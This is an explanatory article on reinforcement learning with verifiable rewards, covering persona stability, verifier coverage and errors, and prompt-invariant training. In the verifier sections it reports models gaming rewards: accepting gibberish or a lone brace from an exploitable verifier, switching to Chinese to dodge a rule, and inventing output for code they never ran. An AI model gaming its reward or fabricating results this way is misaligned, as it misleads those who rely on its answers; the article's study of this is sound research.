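Many applications start every conversation with a *system prompt*, instructions that users normally don't see. It often gives the model a role, or *persona*, such as teacher or lawyer. A persona shouldn't affect whether the model can solve 3x + 2 = 14, but it sometimes does. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023) reports that personas did not improve performance overall on 2,410 factual questions, and that the effect of any particular persona was largely random.

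The PerMix-RLVR paper, published in April 2026 about a training method of that name, tests how RLVR changes a model's sensitivity to persona prompts. It concludes that RLVR makes models less sensitive to personas, but also worse at playing them. Unlike the ordering puzzles, these tests use ordinary mathematics problems, and the model writes out its reasoning.

### The worst persona divided by the best

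The PerMix-RLVR paper tests a model on the same problems under 16 personas, including a physics professor, a carpenter, a kindergartener and a character who is "dumb and lazy". The *persona stability score* is the model's accuracy under its worst persona divided by its accuracy under its best. If a model solves 80% of problems as a teacher, 76% as a lawyer and 60% as a kindergartener, its score is 60/80 = 0.75. A score of 1 means equal accuracy under every persona.

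Because the score is a ratio, the same gap in accuracy lowers it less when accuracy is high. A model whose accuracy ranges from 40% to 50% scores 0.80, while one that ranges from 80% to 90% scores 0.89. If a single persona reduces accuracy to zero, the score is zero regardless of accuracy under the other fifteen.

Chance also lowers the score. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B's accuracy under a given persona typically varied by about five points between runs. Averaging five runs leaves a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the best and worst of the 16 persona averages would typically differ by 7.7 points even if personas had no effect. At the model's average accuracy of about 25.5%, that gap gives a score of 0.74, the same as the measured score. We therefore can't conclude from this score that personas affected the model on AIME.

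### Released models differ, but in more than RLVR

The researchers first compared 12 released models from three families. The scores below follow the order of the model sizes.

| Family | Billions of parameters | Stability on MATH-500 | Stability on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 32 | 0.88, 0.97, 0.97, 0.96, 0.97 | 0.14, 0.53, 0.75, 0.74, 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | 0.50, 0.70, 0.87, 0.92 | 0.00, 0.39, 0.62, 0.58 |
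| Llama 3 | 1, 8, 70 | 0.50, 0.71, 0.93 | 0.00, 0.30, 0.71 |

Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain Qwen3's lead. Qwen3-0.6B and Llama 3.1 8B both solve around 45% of MATH-500 under a typical persona, but Qwen3-0.6B has a stability score of 0.88 and Llama 3.1 8B has 0.71. How the model families were trained probably also matters.

RLVR may not be the reason for this stability. Of the five Qwen3 models, only the 32B model was itself trained with reinforcement learning, and the distilled 4B model is just as stable. Google also rewarded correct mathematics when training Gemma 3, while Meta relied mainly on supervised tuning and preference training for Llama 3, so the model families can't be clearly separated into those with and without RLVR.

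A rival explanation is that some models follow system prompts more closely than others. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, compared six models and found that those more heavily optimised to follow system prompts, such as Llama, lost more accuracy on MMLU when given a persona. The same models gained more on safety tests, where following the persona was the correct behaviour. If this explanation is right, Llama's low stability is partly due to how closely it follows system prompts.

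The scores for Llama 3.3 70B fit this explanation. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was between 70.8% and 72.6% under 15 of the personas, but 67.5% under the "dumb and lazy" persona, whose prompt asks for answers "without much effort or detail". Removing that persona would raise the model's stability score from 0.93 to 0.97, so most of its apparent instability comes from one prompt that more or less asks for worse work.

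Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Personas* that a persona's level of education may reasonably affect performance, but its name or favourite colour should not. In their tests of nine models, irrelevant details like these lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case, and larger models were not significantly more robust. The PerMix-RLVR evaluation has no personas that differ only in a name or colour, and its stability score counts any difference in performance between personas as a fault.

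### The controlled runs

To isolate the effect of training, the researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in several ways on GSM8K's training problems. Ordinary RLVR used GRPO with eight rollouts per problem and no personas. PerMix-RLVR (persona-mixed RLVR) paired each problem with a persona drawn at random from a pool of 25 and kept the same reward. The researchers also distilled solutions from larger models, with and without personas.

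The table gives the range from the worst to the best persona. None of the 16 test personas appeared in training, though some closely resemble personas that did. For example, the kindergartener in the test is similar to an elementary school student in training.

| Training | GSM8K, worst to best | Stability | MATH-500, worst to best | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR | 84.0% to 87.6% | 0.959 | 34.0% to 49.6% | 0.675 |
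| Persona-mixed RLVR | 84.9% to 87.0% | 0.975 | 41.0% to 48.6% | 0.818 |
| Distillation from Qwen3-32B | 80.4% to 84.7% | 0.949 | 37.6% to 48.2% | 0.764 |
| The same, with personas | 81.0% to 85.3% | 0.949 | 40.7% to 47.8% | 0.839 |

(The published MATH-500 scores are slightly lower than the ratios of the accuracies beside them, which would be 0.685, 0.844, 0.780 and 0.851. The order is the same either way.)

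The researchers report that ordinary RLVR improved both accuracy and stability over the starting model in mathematics. But in their comparison of released models, the same starting model scores 0.715 for stability on MATH-500, higher than the 0.675 it scores after RLVR. The two evaluations may have used different prompts or scoring, so this doesn't prove that stability fell, but it makes the claimed improvement on MATH-500 uncertain.

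Mixing personas into RLVR training had a clearer effect on MATH-500. Compared with ordinary RLVR, accuracy rose by 7 points under the worst persona and fell by 1 point under the best, while the average barely changed. Distilled models were at least as stable, whether or not their training included personas, so stability on MATH-500 doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. However, both distilled models had lower average accuracy on the two benchmarks.

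The results on other tests are mixed. On the easy problems of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, stability went from 0.741 before training to 0.721 after ordinary RLVR and 0.767 after persona-mixed RLVR. On the medium problems, the model trained with ordinary RLVR had the highest stability of the three, but none of the models exceeded 4% accuracy with any persona. On AIME 2024, stability fell from 0.286 to 0.250 with ordinary RLVR and to 0.200 with persona-mixed RLVR. The AIME scores are based on very few correct answers. Before training, the model got 2 of 150 attempts right with its worst persona and 7 with its best.

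Average accuracy on AIME is more informative because it combines all 16 personas. It rose from 2.7% to 5.8% after ordinary RLVR, even though that training included no personas. This is some evidence against the trigger hypothesis, which predicts little gain when the prompt contains something new. With persona mixing, the average reached only 3.8%, so mixing may have reduced the gain on hard problems.

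### Why rewarding answers might filter out a persona

The verifier checks only the answer, so a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model writes like a professor or like a child. According to the proposed explanation, training therefore affects style only through how often each style leads to correct answers.

As in Ni and colleagues' theorem, training balances the reward against a penalty for departing from the original model, weighted by β. If π₀(y) is the original probability of response y to a given prompt, the best possible new probability is

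π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(V/β) / Z,

where V is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Before the division by Z, training multiplies the probability of every correct response by a = e^(1/β) and leaves the wrong ones unchanged. Now group the responses by style. If a share μ of the responses in some style is correct, the probability of that style is multiplied by

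1 + (a − 1)μ,

again before the division by Z. Styles that more often lead to correct answers gain at the expense of the others.

For example, let a = 20 and suppose that the kindergartener persona makes a model write childishly 60% of the time and plainly otherwise. Suppose also that 10% of childish responses and 60% of plain ones are correct. The multipliers are then 2.9 and 12.4, so the childish share falls from 60% to 26%. Overall accuracy rises from 30% to about 90%, both because of this shift and because each style becomes more accurate.

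The researchers also prove that this kind of training can't lower the stability score on a single problem. The proof again uses the accuracy formula from Ni and colleagues, which multiplies low accuracies by a larger factor than high ones. The ratio of worst to best accuracy therefore rises or stays the same, but the absolute gap can still grow. In the example given with that theorem, accuracies of 50% and 1% rise to 95% and 17%, so the stability score goes from 0.02 to 0.18 while the gap widens from 49 to 78 percentage points.

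The guarantee also fails for averages over several problems. On a benchmark of two problems, the model might solve each half the time as a teacher, but always solve the first and never the second as a lawyer. Both personas would average 50%, so stability would be 1. Strong training could raise the teacher's score to nearly 100% on both problems, but the lawyer would still never solve the second, so stability would fall to about 0.5. MATH-500 scores are averages over 500 problems, so a drop in stability there wouldn't contradict the theorem.

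The proof is also limited because it describes the best model for prompts that include the persona, and ordinary RLVR never trains on such prompts. Any filtering it learns therefore has to carry over from prompts without personas. The theorem fits persona-mixed training better, although that training doesn't include the test personas either.

The researchers acknowledge that the division into style and reasoning is a simplification, and one of their sample responses shows why. They asked a model in the role of a kindergartener for the distance between two points. The starting model declined, with the excuse that its teacher had "only taught me numbers 1 to 10". After ordinary RLVR, it opened with the same excuse but then applied Pythagoras' theorem in childish language and reached √117. In this example, training removed the refusal to try but kept the style. If that is common, part of the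 gain in stability comes from the model giving an answer at all, much like the gains from learning to finish responses in a readable form.

### What happens to role-play

The researchers measured role-play with PersonaGym, a benchmark that uses language models as judges. *Persona consistency* measures whether a model keeps its assigned identity when questioned, and *linguistic habits* measures whether it talks as that persona would. The last column also includes measures of the model's actions, its justifications and how well it avoids toxic language.

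| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Persona consistency | Linguistic habits | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.19 | 2.44 | 2.76 |
| Supervised tuning on plain solutions | 2.53 | 2.31 | 2.39 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 3.06 | 2.13 | 2.79 |
| Persona-mixed RLVR | 3.41 | 2.44 | 2.87 |

Ordinary RLVR lowered both measures closest to staying in character, but consistency fell much less than under supervised tuning, and the overall average rose slightly. The fall in consistency was also small in absolute terms, from 3.19 to 3.06. All the scores are multiples of 1/32, as we would expect if two judges each gave one whole-number rating for each of 16 personas. If so, consistency fell by a total of four points across 32 ratings, and mixing, which raised it from 3.06 to 3.41, added 11.

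Mixing in personas may help because the model has to solve problems while a persona is present, so it can learn to stay in character and still be right. In the kindergartener example, the persona-mixed model reached the correct answer, 3√13, and said a friend knew how to simplify the root. But the reward doesn't require staying in character. A model that ignored the system prompt would earn full reward for correct answers and could have perfect persona stability.

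Other work gives some reason to worry about that outcome. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025), Fu, Gu and colleagues added instructions such as "use no commas" to mathematics problems. They found that training for reasoning, whether supervised or by reinforcement learning, often made models follow such instructions less well. *ReasonIF* (2025) reports that even the best of the open models it tested followed instructions about how to reason in fewer than 25% of cases. Some of the decline in role-play may also come from reasoning itself. In *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (2025), asking models to reason step by step, without any new training, tended to make role-play worse on four of six benchmarks.

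### A milder change than rewording

Stability across personas is a weaker requirement than robustness to presentation, because a persona changes the context but leaves every word of the problem in place. The model doesn't have to recognise a paraphrased problem as the same one or work out an unfamiliar notation.

*Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026) tested five models on multiple-choice questions with 41 personas and 48 combinations of prompt format and sampling temperature. Changing the format of the task prompt generally caused more instability than rephrasing the persona. Extra material inside a problem can do much more damage. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), Grok-3-Beta's accuracy on reasoning steps fell from 43% to 19% as the number of irrelevant statements in word problems rose from one to fifteen. Neither study compares models before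 and after RLVR, but the results suggest that robustness to personas may not extend to changes in the problem itself.

The stability score also misses sensitivity to whether the prompt includes a persona. It compares personas only with one another, so a model that did equally badly under every persona would score 1 even if it did much better with none. This is a realistic concern, because Hu and colleagues found that almost any persona improved the reasoning, coding and science scores of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Those models responded to the presence of a persona but hardly to which persona it was.

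Average accuracy can also hide changes on individual problems, as it does with paraphrases. In Guerra-Solano and Li's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B's overall accuracy had a standard deviation of about one point. Yet of the questions it answered correctly at least once under a given persona, it missed 58% in at least one of the 48 settings. Some of these misses are due to sampling noise accumulating over many attempts, but a ratio of two averages would show almost none of this variation.

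The PerMix-RLVR results are therefore evidence against the strong claim that RLVR only helps on the exact form of prompt used in training, since accuracy rose under personas that ordinary training never included. Given the argument from verifier coverage, though, untested ways of writing the problem may not behave like untested personas.

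## The argument that verifier coverage decides what is learned

The persona experiments left the wording of the problem unchanged. One reason to expect more trouble when the problem itself looks different is that training can shape only the behaviour that the reward applies to. What a model learns should therefore depend on the *coverage* of its verifier. *Answer coverage* is the range of forms in which the verifier accepts a correct answer, and *prompt coverage* is the range of presentations on which training uses the verifier. Tang and colleagues prove a result about each.

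### Correct answers that earn nothing

Suppose a model samples eight rollouts for one problem. Two give the correct answer in a box, three give the correct answer without a box, and three give a wrong answer. A verifier that checks only boxed answers gives the first two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0, so the advantages are the same as in the earlier example with two correct rollouts out of eight. If the verifier accepted all five correct answers, the mean reward would be 0.625 and the standard deviation 0.484.

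| Rollouts | Advantage, box-only verifier | Advantage, verifier that accepts every form |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct, boxed | +1.73 | +0.77 |
| Three correct, not boxed | −0.58 | +0.77 |
| Three wrong | −0.58 | −1.29 |

With the box-only verifier, GRPO penalizes the three correct but unboxed solutions as much as the wrong ones. If none of the wrong answers is boxed either, a verifier that rewarded any boxed answer, correct or not, would give this group the same rewards.

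A verifier that accepts few answer forms also leaves more groups without any update, especially on hard problems. If a model is right in 10% of its attempts and independently uses the accepted form in 40%, 4% of its rollouts earn a reward. In 72% of groups, none of the eight rollouts earns one. If the verifier accepted every form, that would happen in 43% of groups.

Tang and colleagues ask how much of the variation in the reward carries information about correctness. Let p_f be the probability that a rollout has the required format and p_c the probability that its answer is correct, and assume that the two are independent. A rollout earns 1 with probability p_f·p_c, so the variance of the reward is p_f·p_c·(1 − p_f·p_c). Among well-formatted rollouts, the reward depends only on correctness, and they contribute p_f·p_c·(1 − p_c) to the total. The rest of the variance comes from the difference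 between well-formatted and badly formatted rollouts. The share that concerns correctness is therefore

(1 − p_c) / (1 − p_f·p_c).

For a problem that the model solves half the time, this share is 0.63 when 40% of rollouts have the right format and 0.95 when 95% do. A reward that favours the box raises p_f during training, so the distortion shrinks. Once nearly every rollout has a box, nearly all the remaining variation in reward comes from whether the answer is correct.

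Correctness and formatting are probably not independent, because a model that finishes its solution is more likely both to be right and to box the result. Without assuming independence, the formula still holds if p_c is replaced by p, the fraction of well-formatted rollouts that are correct. If 50% of all rollouts are correct but 80% of the well-formatted ones are, the formula's value at p_f = 0.4 drops from 0.63 to 0.29. It is zero for the group of eight above, where no wrong answer is boxed.

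For a real model the loss may be moderate. In the *Surrogate Signals* experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used the right format in 87.3% of its responses before training, and 70.7% of those were correct. That gives a share of about 0.77 if we treat all the problems as equally hard. Tang and colleagues caution that the share is only a proxy. It describes the rewards, not the quality of the resulting update.

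### Presentations that training leaves out

The earlier proof about prompt coverage shows that two *policies*, or rules for responding to prompts, can earn equal rewards in training but different rewards on an unseen format. Suppose every training prompt asks for a boxed answer, while at test time 80% of prompts ask for a box and 20% ask for a line that begins with "Answer:". Policy A always uses a box, and policy B uses whatever form the prompt requests. Both solve every problem, so both earn the maximum reward in training. At test time, A earns 0.8 on average and B earns 1.

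The gap of 0.2 is the unseen format's share of the test times the range of the reward, so it would be 0.4 if rewards ran from −1 to 1. The proof makes four assumptions:

- Training never samples the unseen format.
- No answer can satisfy both the unseen format and a trained one.
- The model is flexible enough to represent both policies.
- The verifier gives full reward to a correct answer in the requested format and the minimum to an answer in another format.

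Policy A never gets the mathematics wrong, so a test verifier with broader answer coverage would remove the gap. To extend the argument to wording, we need a policy that solves the notebook problem when it is written as an equation but fails when it is written as a story. A more abstract result from Tang and colleagues allows for such policies. If the training prompts make up a vanishing fraction of all possible prompts, infinitely many rules agree with the correct one throughout training and differ from it elsewhere, so they all earn the same training reward.

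They also prove that, for any policy, the average reward at test time differs from the average in training by at most the range of the reward times the *total variation distance* between the two mixtures of presentations. This distance is the share of probability that one would have to move to turn one mixture into the other. In the example it is 0.2, and policy A does as badly as the limit allows. Adding some "Answer:" prompts to the training would lower the limit for any policy.

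### How real verifiers fail

Commonly used verifiers differ a great deal in the answers they accept. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Esther Xin (2026) audited four of them by rewriting reference answers using rules that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. A verifier that rejects one of these rewrites has certainly made an error, so nobody needs to judge the case. Xin also included rules that deliberately change the meaning, for a total of 43 rules. The audit used 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts. Xin scored each verifier only on the categories of answer it is meant to handle.

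| Verifier | Equivalent answers accepted | Main failures, with the share of that category rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Square roots (35.1%), fractions and decimals (25.4%) |
| Text, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | No rejections, but no verdict on the other 12.7%, including all sets and unreduced fractions |
| math-verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | Sets (37.5%), spaces and punctuation (37.2%) |
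| math-verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (50.0%), LaTeX mathematics markers (48.8%) |

The last two rows are settings of a single library from Hugging Face, yet they disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs.

Xin concludes that the main problem is untidy text rather than difficult mathematics, because spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures of math-verify's default setting. But that figure depends on the mix of tests. About half of the rewritten answers tested spaces or punctuation, and the verifier rejected sets just as often. Xin acknowledges that real outputs would contain these variants in other proportions, and a model that boxes its answer probably seldom puts a full stop inside the box.

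The audit also found wrong answers that earn a reward. The verifier in the second row accepts numbers within 0.01% of the reference, so it accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or higher.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested verifiers on real model responses. They used GPT-4o to judge which responses were correct, after checking that it agreed closely with human judges. When rule-based verifiers accepted an answer, they were right more than 99% of the time, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest of the four datasets. Typical rules don't match 90° with 0.5π, or 180 minutes with 3 hours. The verifiers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which Huang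 and colleagues attribute to the harder problems that only those models solve.

### Slower learning or different learning

A verifier that rejects some correct answers may only delay training, or it may change what the model learns. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding known errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, mainly with DAPO, the GRPO variant mentioned earlier.

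In one run, the verifier rejected correct answers if the response contained `\[`, the LaTeX command that opens a displayed formula. The models usually write this command when trained with a perfect verifier. In this run they first stopped using it, then learned to do the arithmetic, and ended up about as accurate as when trained with a perfect verifier. The verifier's coverage decided how the models wrote their answers, but it only delayed their learning of arithmetic. In a more extreme run, the verifier rejected correct answers in English. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report that models got around this rule by answering in Chinese.

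Accepting wrong answers did more harm. When the verifier accepted any answer close to the true one, almost every rollout soon earned a reward, and accuracy stopped improving. Gupta and Joshi report 85.6% accuracy after training with a perfect verifier, 64.3% when the verifier accepted every response containing "Certainly", and 0.6% when it accepted every response containing "python".

The trained models' responses explain the difference between the two words. With "Certainly", the model added a cheerful opening and then mostly solved the problem as before. With "python", it wrote code that it had no means of running and then made up the output, giving −33.054 for a sum that equals 79.637. (In *Spurious Rewards*, the same habit raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy, so whether an accidental reward does harm also depends on the model and the task.)

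These two kinds of error affect a model's best strategy differently. If a verifier wrongly rejects some correct answers but never accepts wrong ones, the model must still be right to earn full reward, and it has a reason to find a form that the verifier accepts. If a verifier accepts wrong answers that the model can easily produce, the model no longer needs to be right to earn full reward.

With real reference answers, though, a verifier that rejects correct answers seems to lower the model's final score as well as slow its training. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, a collection of competition problems, and averaged its scores on six mathematics benchmarks. The average rose from 41.0% to 55.0% with a rule-based verifier, and to 57.3% when a small language model rechecked every answer that the rules rejected. Longer training did not close the gap. Gupta and Joshi cite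 a similar experiment in which correcting such errors raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

One explanation is that the models in the arithmetic experiment could always switch to an accepted form. On some real problems, the model may never write the answer in a form that matches the reference, so it learns nothing from them. Gupta and Joshi mention supporting evidence from Egashira and colleagues, whose models stopped improving early when the verifier rejected correct answers across a whole domain. Even so, in Huang and colleagues' experiment, the rule-based verifier produced 14.0 of the 16.3 points gained.

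A more accurate verifier isn't always better for training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model used as a second check, and it then recognised more of the correct answers that the rules had missed. After about 450 training steps, the model being trained began to exploit this verifier, which accepted a lone "{" or a long stretch of gibberish as correct. Its reward rose sharply while its true accuracy fell. Even the best checkpoint from this run scored only 55.6%. Another verifier, xVerify-3B, judges answers without first writing out any reasoning, and it showed no sign of this problem in a similar run.

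Answer coverage matters most when the answers are complicated. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (*Reasoning over mathematical objects*, 2026) built the Principia Collection, about 249,000 problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base using GRPO and three different verifiers, either on these problems or on DeepScaleR, whose answers are mostly numbers. The model's average score before training was 13.3.

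| Training problems | math-verify (rules) | general-verifier (1.5B model) | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 28.7 | 29.9 | 30.5 |
| Principia Collection | 16.3 | 9.5 | 31.8 |

Training on Principia with math-verify also cut the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.5% to 5.5%. We can't attribute this drop to rejected correct answers alone, because math-verify also accepts wrong ones. Human annotators examined 168 comparisons on which math-verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed. We calculate from the published rates that math-verify had rejected 70 correct answers and accepted 88 wrong ones.

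The general-verifier agreed with the annotators on 82.7% of the same comparisons, but training with it gave the worst result. A plausible cause is that the model learned to exploit the verifier. In Huang and colleagues' tests, this verifier accepted various kinds of non-answer in 3.6% to 28.5% of attempts.

### Which policy does training find?

The proposition leaves open whether training produces policy A or policy B, and Tang and colleagues explicitly make no claim about what a particular algorithm will learn. Any limited set of training examples leaves the same question open. For example, the reward on the training problems wouldn't rule out a model that solves 3x + 2 = 14 on every day except Tuesday, but we don't expect training to produce one.

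There are two reasons to expect a more general policy. First, all prompts share the same parameters, so the network would have to learn to tell some prompts apart to make an exception for them. Second, training starts from a pretrained model that has already been trained on many wordings and can usually follow a request for a particular answer format. Training would have to undo some of that ability to arrive at policy A. Neither reason guarantees a general policy. Tang and colleagues point out that if training favours simple rules, it will produce a shortcut whenever the shortcut is simpler than the general solution.

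The experiments described so far fit a division between habits and skills. Lyu's re-scored models boxed their answers much more often after RLVR on mathematics, even on questions from other subjects, which is how policy A behaves. But accuracy on Jiang and Zhai's ordering puzzles rose by more than 20 points in vocabularies never used in training. The clearest exception comes from Ni and colleagues, who found that training on the first alphabet lowered scores on the second. After GRPO, Tang and colleagues' own models, which read images as well as text, also lost some accuracy under unfamiliar templates.

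The Principia experiments come close to testing this argument directly. No training answer was a letter or a single number, so multiple-choice questions and ordinary AIME problems both required a kind of answer that training had never rewarded. The evaluation also used mathematics and engineering questions from the SuperGPQA benchmark, both with and without their answer options. GPT-OSS-120B was the verifier in training. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training.

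| Model | SuperGPQA without options | SuperGPQA with options | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 13.8 → 28.3 | 20.4 → 38.8 | 3.7 → 10.7 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Long-Base | 3.8 → 20.0 | 6.5 → 33.5 | 0.6 → 20.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 12.2 → 33.9 | 20.5 → 45.5 | 10.2 → 24.0 |
| Qwen3-4B (already a reasoning model) | 41.8 → 47.1 | 58.9 → 63.8 | 64.9 → 78.1 |

The gains with options were as large as those without, or larger. If the models had learned only to produce the kind of answer that earned a reward, the last two columns should hardly have changed. This is strong evidence against the idea that answer coverage determines the limits of what a model learns.

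Some of the base models' improvement probably comes from giving answers in a readable format. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions with four options each, random guessing would score 25%, but before training OctoThinker scored 11.7% and Qwen3-4B-Base 18.1%. Many of their responses must have contained no readable choice. After training, they scored 33.6% and 43.6%.

The reasoning model gives cleaner evidence because it already answered such questions well. It gained about 5 points on SuperGPQA both with and without options, and the gap between the two stayed at 17 points. The gains were parallel, but listing the options changes more than the presentation, since a model can test each option and rule some out.

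Aggarwal and colleagues also generated problems on the same subjects with either numerical or multiple-choice answers and trained Qwen3-4B-Base on each kind separately.

| Answers in training | PrincipiaBench (mathematical objects) | SuperGPQA with options | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 11.3 | 20.5 | 18.1 | 12.5 |
| Mathematical objects | 29.7 | 45.5 | 43.6 | 22.7 |
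| Numbers | 27.3 | 46.1 | 43.5 | 27.0 |
| Multiple choice | 25.0 | 34.7 | 29.3 | 17.7 |

Training on numerical answers alone improved performance on mathematical objects by 87% as much as training on the objects themselves. The model trained on multiple-choice questions did worst on multiple-choice tests, probably because a guess can earn the reward. A model can choose the right letter after a bad argument or none, but it is unlikely to get a matrix or a piecewise function right by luck. If so, how strongly a reward favours sound reasoning matters more than whether the training answers look like the test answers.

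Covering more kinds of answer in one training run didn't help either. The average over all the tests was 31.8 after training on mathematical objects alone, 29.9 after objects and numbers together, and 28.4 after all three kinds. Combining the weights of two models, one trained on objects and the other on numbers, raised the average to 33.2. That takes two full training runs, while a single mixed run as long as one of them divides its steps between the kinds of answer.

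## Training on several presentations of the same problem

A model trained on one presentation of a problem may behave differently on others, so an obvious remedy is to train on several. Persona-mixed RLVR did this by varying the system prompt. Other methods vary the instructions around a problem or rewrite the problem itself, and some also reward the model for giving the same answer to every version.

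### One template or five

Tang and colleagues trained two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, in three ways. Ordinary GRPO put every question in the same template. *Multi-template GRPO* drew one of five templates for each question. Their own method, *Prompt-Invariant RLVR* (PIRL), used the same five templates and added a new reward, an adversary that disturbs the prompt, and a penalty for inconsistency. They trained separate models for exam questions, medical images and documents.

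The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three random seeds. In each cell, the first number is for the training template, and the second is for templates drawn from a pool of up to 15 that keep the question's meaning. All rows except the last are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. We calculated the averages.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GRPO, five templates | PIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 68.4 → 69.6 | 70.1 → 65.7 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 68.6 → 68.9 |
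| MMK12 (school mathematics and science) | 53.1 → 54.1 | 54.9 → 54.1 | 54.9 → 54.0 | 55.3 → 55.7 |
| OlympiadBench (physics) | 8.5 → 7.2 | 7.5 → 5.9 | 7.8 → 7.6 | 9.6 → 10.7 |
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 64.7 → 66.3 | 73.5 → 71.2 | 71.0 → 69.7 | 72.6 → 73.4 |
| PathVQA (pathology) | 43.0 → 42.4 | 48.1 → 41.4 | 45.8 → 43.2 | 49.3 → 48.5 |
| GMAI-MMBench (medicine) | 44.8 → 42.4 | 42.1 → 39.7 | 42.2 → 40.9 | 44.8 → 42.1 |
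| DocVQA (documents) | 66.8 → 67.2 | 69.1 → 66.7 | 68.9 → 68.0 | 69.5 → 69.7 |
| Average | 49.9 → 49.9 | 52.2 → 49.2 | 51.5 → 50.4 | 52.8 → 52.7 |
| Average, Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.4 → 55.8 | 57.5 → 56.3 | 57.0 → 56.1 | 58.4 → 57.8 |

The published error margins on these changes range from 0.4 to 0.7 points, and Tang and colleagues treat differences under about 1.5 points as inconclusive.

On average, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by 2.3 points on the training template but slightly lowered it on the changed templates, which is close to what the trigger hypothesis predicts. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gain was 2.1 points on the training template and 0.5 on the others. The pattern varies between benchmarks. On the radiology questions, GRPO raised accuracy by 8.8 points on the training template, and 4.9 of those points remained when the template changed. On GMAI-MMBench, the GRPO-trained model lost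 2.4 points when the template changed, but so did the untrained model, so we can't attribute that loss to RLVR.

PIRL's radiology results are better evidence for the method than its stability on MathVista. On MathVista, training raised its score on the original template by only 0.2 points, and with changed templates it scored 68.9%, still below the untrained model's 69.6%. On radiology, PIRL gained 7.9 points on the training template and 7.1 on the others.

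The results on the second base model may be weaker confirmation than they seem. With both multi-template GRPO and PIRL, the score on each of the three medical benchmarks changes by the same amount, to one decimal place, for both base models. With PIRL, for example, the changes are +0.8, −0.8 and −2.7 for both models. Separate training runs would rarely agree so exactly, so the raw results are worth checking.

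The new templates reword the instructions and can change where the model must put its answer, so some of the lost points may come from answer format rather than weaker problem-solving. The published scores are also averages, so we can't tell from them whether a model gives the same answer to a problem when its presentation changes.

In a harsher test, Tang and colleagues also altered the questions and images, for example by adding irrelevant sentences, shuffling the answer options or cropping the picture. On MathVista, accuracy fell to between 20.8% and 24.6% for every model, trained or untrained, because the test turned multiple-choice questions into open ones. On the radiology questions, the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 66.1%, the PIRL model 65.3% and the GRPO model 61.4%. Both kinds of training had raised accuracy by about eight points on the unaltered questions, but neither trained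 model beat the untrained one on the altered questions. With Qwen3-VL-8B, PIRL's lead over the untrained model shrank from 10.7 points to 2.2.

### How PIRL works

Ordinary RLVR maximises the average reward over the training prompts. PIRL starts from a different goal, which is to maximise the reward under the worst presentation of each problem:

max over models of the average over problems x of [ min over presentations τ of the expected reward on τ(x) ].

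Suppose a model solves a problem 90% of the time with one template and 40% with another. Raising the first figure to 100% improves the average but not the worst case, which improves only if the model does better on the second template.

Nobody can search all the possible rewordings of a prompt, so PIRL approximates this goal. It first draws one of the five templates. An adversary then looks for a nearby version of the instructions that lowers the reward. It changes the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the model, rather than the words themselves. The adversary starts with no change. It samples four rollouts, estimates which direction of change would make the low-reward rollouts more probable, and takes a small step that way. It repeats this four times. If the total change exceeds 10% of the typical length of an instruction embedding, the adversary scales it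 back.

The altered embeddings may not correspond to any real sentence. The adversary also does not alter the question or the image, so it simulates a change in the instructions rather than a restatement of the problem. In a further experiment, perturbing the instructions during training improved robustness to reworded instructions, but robustness to altered images required an adversary that altered images.

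The model next produces 16 rollouts for the disturbed prompt, and each receives the reward

R = Rₜ + 0.01 · Rₛ.

Rₜ is +1 for a correct answer in the requested place, 0 for a wrong answer there, and −1 if the extractor finds no answer there. Rₛ is a score between 0 and 1 from a fixed model that estimates whether one text follows from another. It is meant to reflect the response's meaning regardless of format. The weight on Rₛ is too small to change the order of the three Rₜ outcomes.

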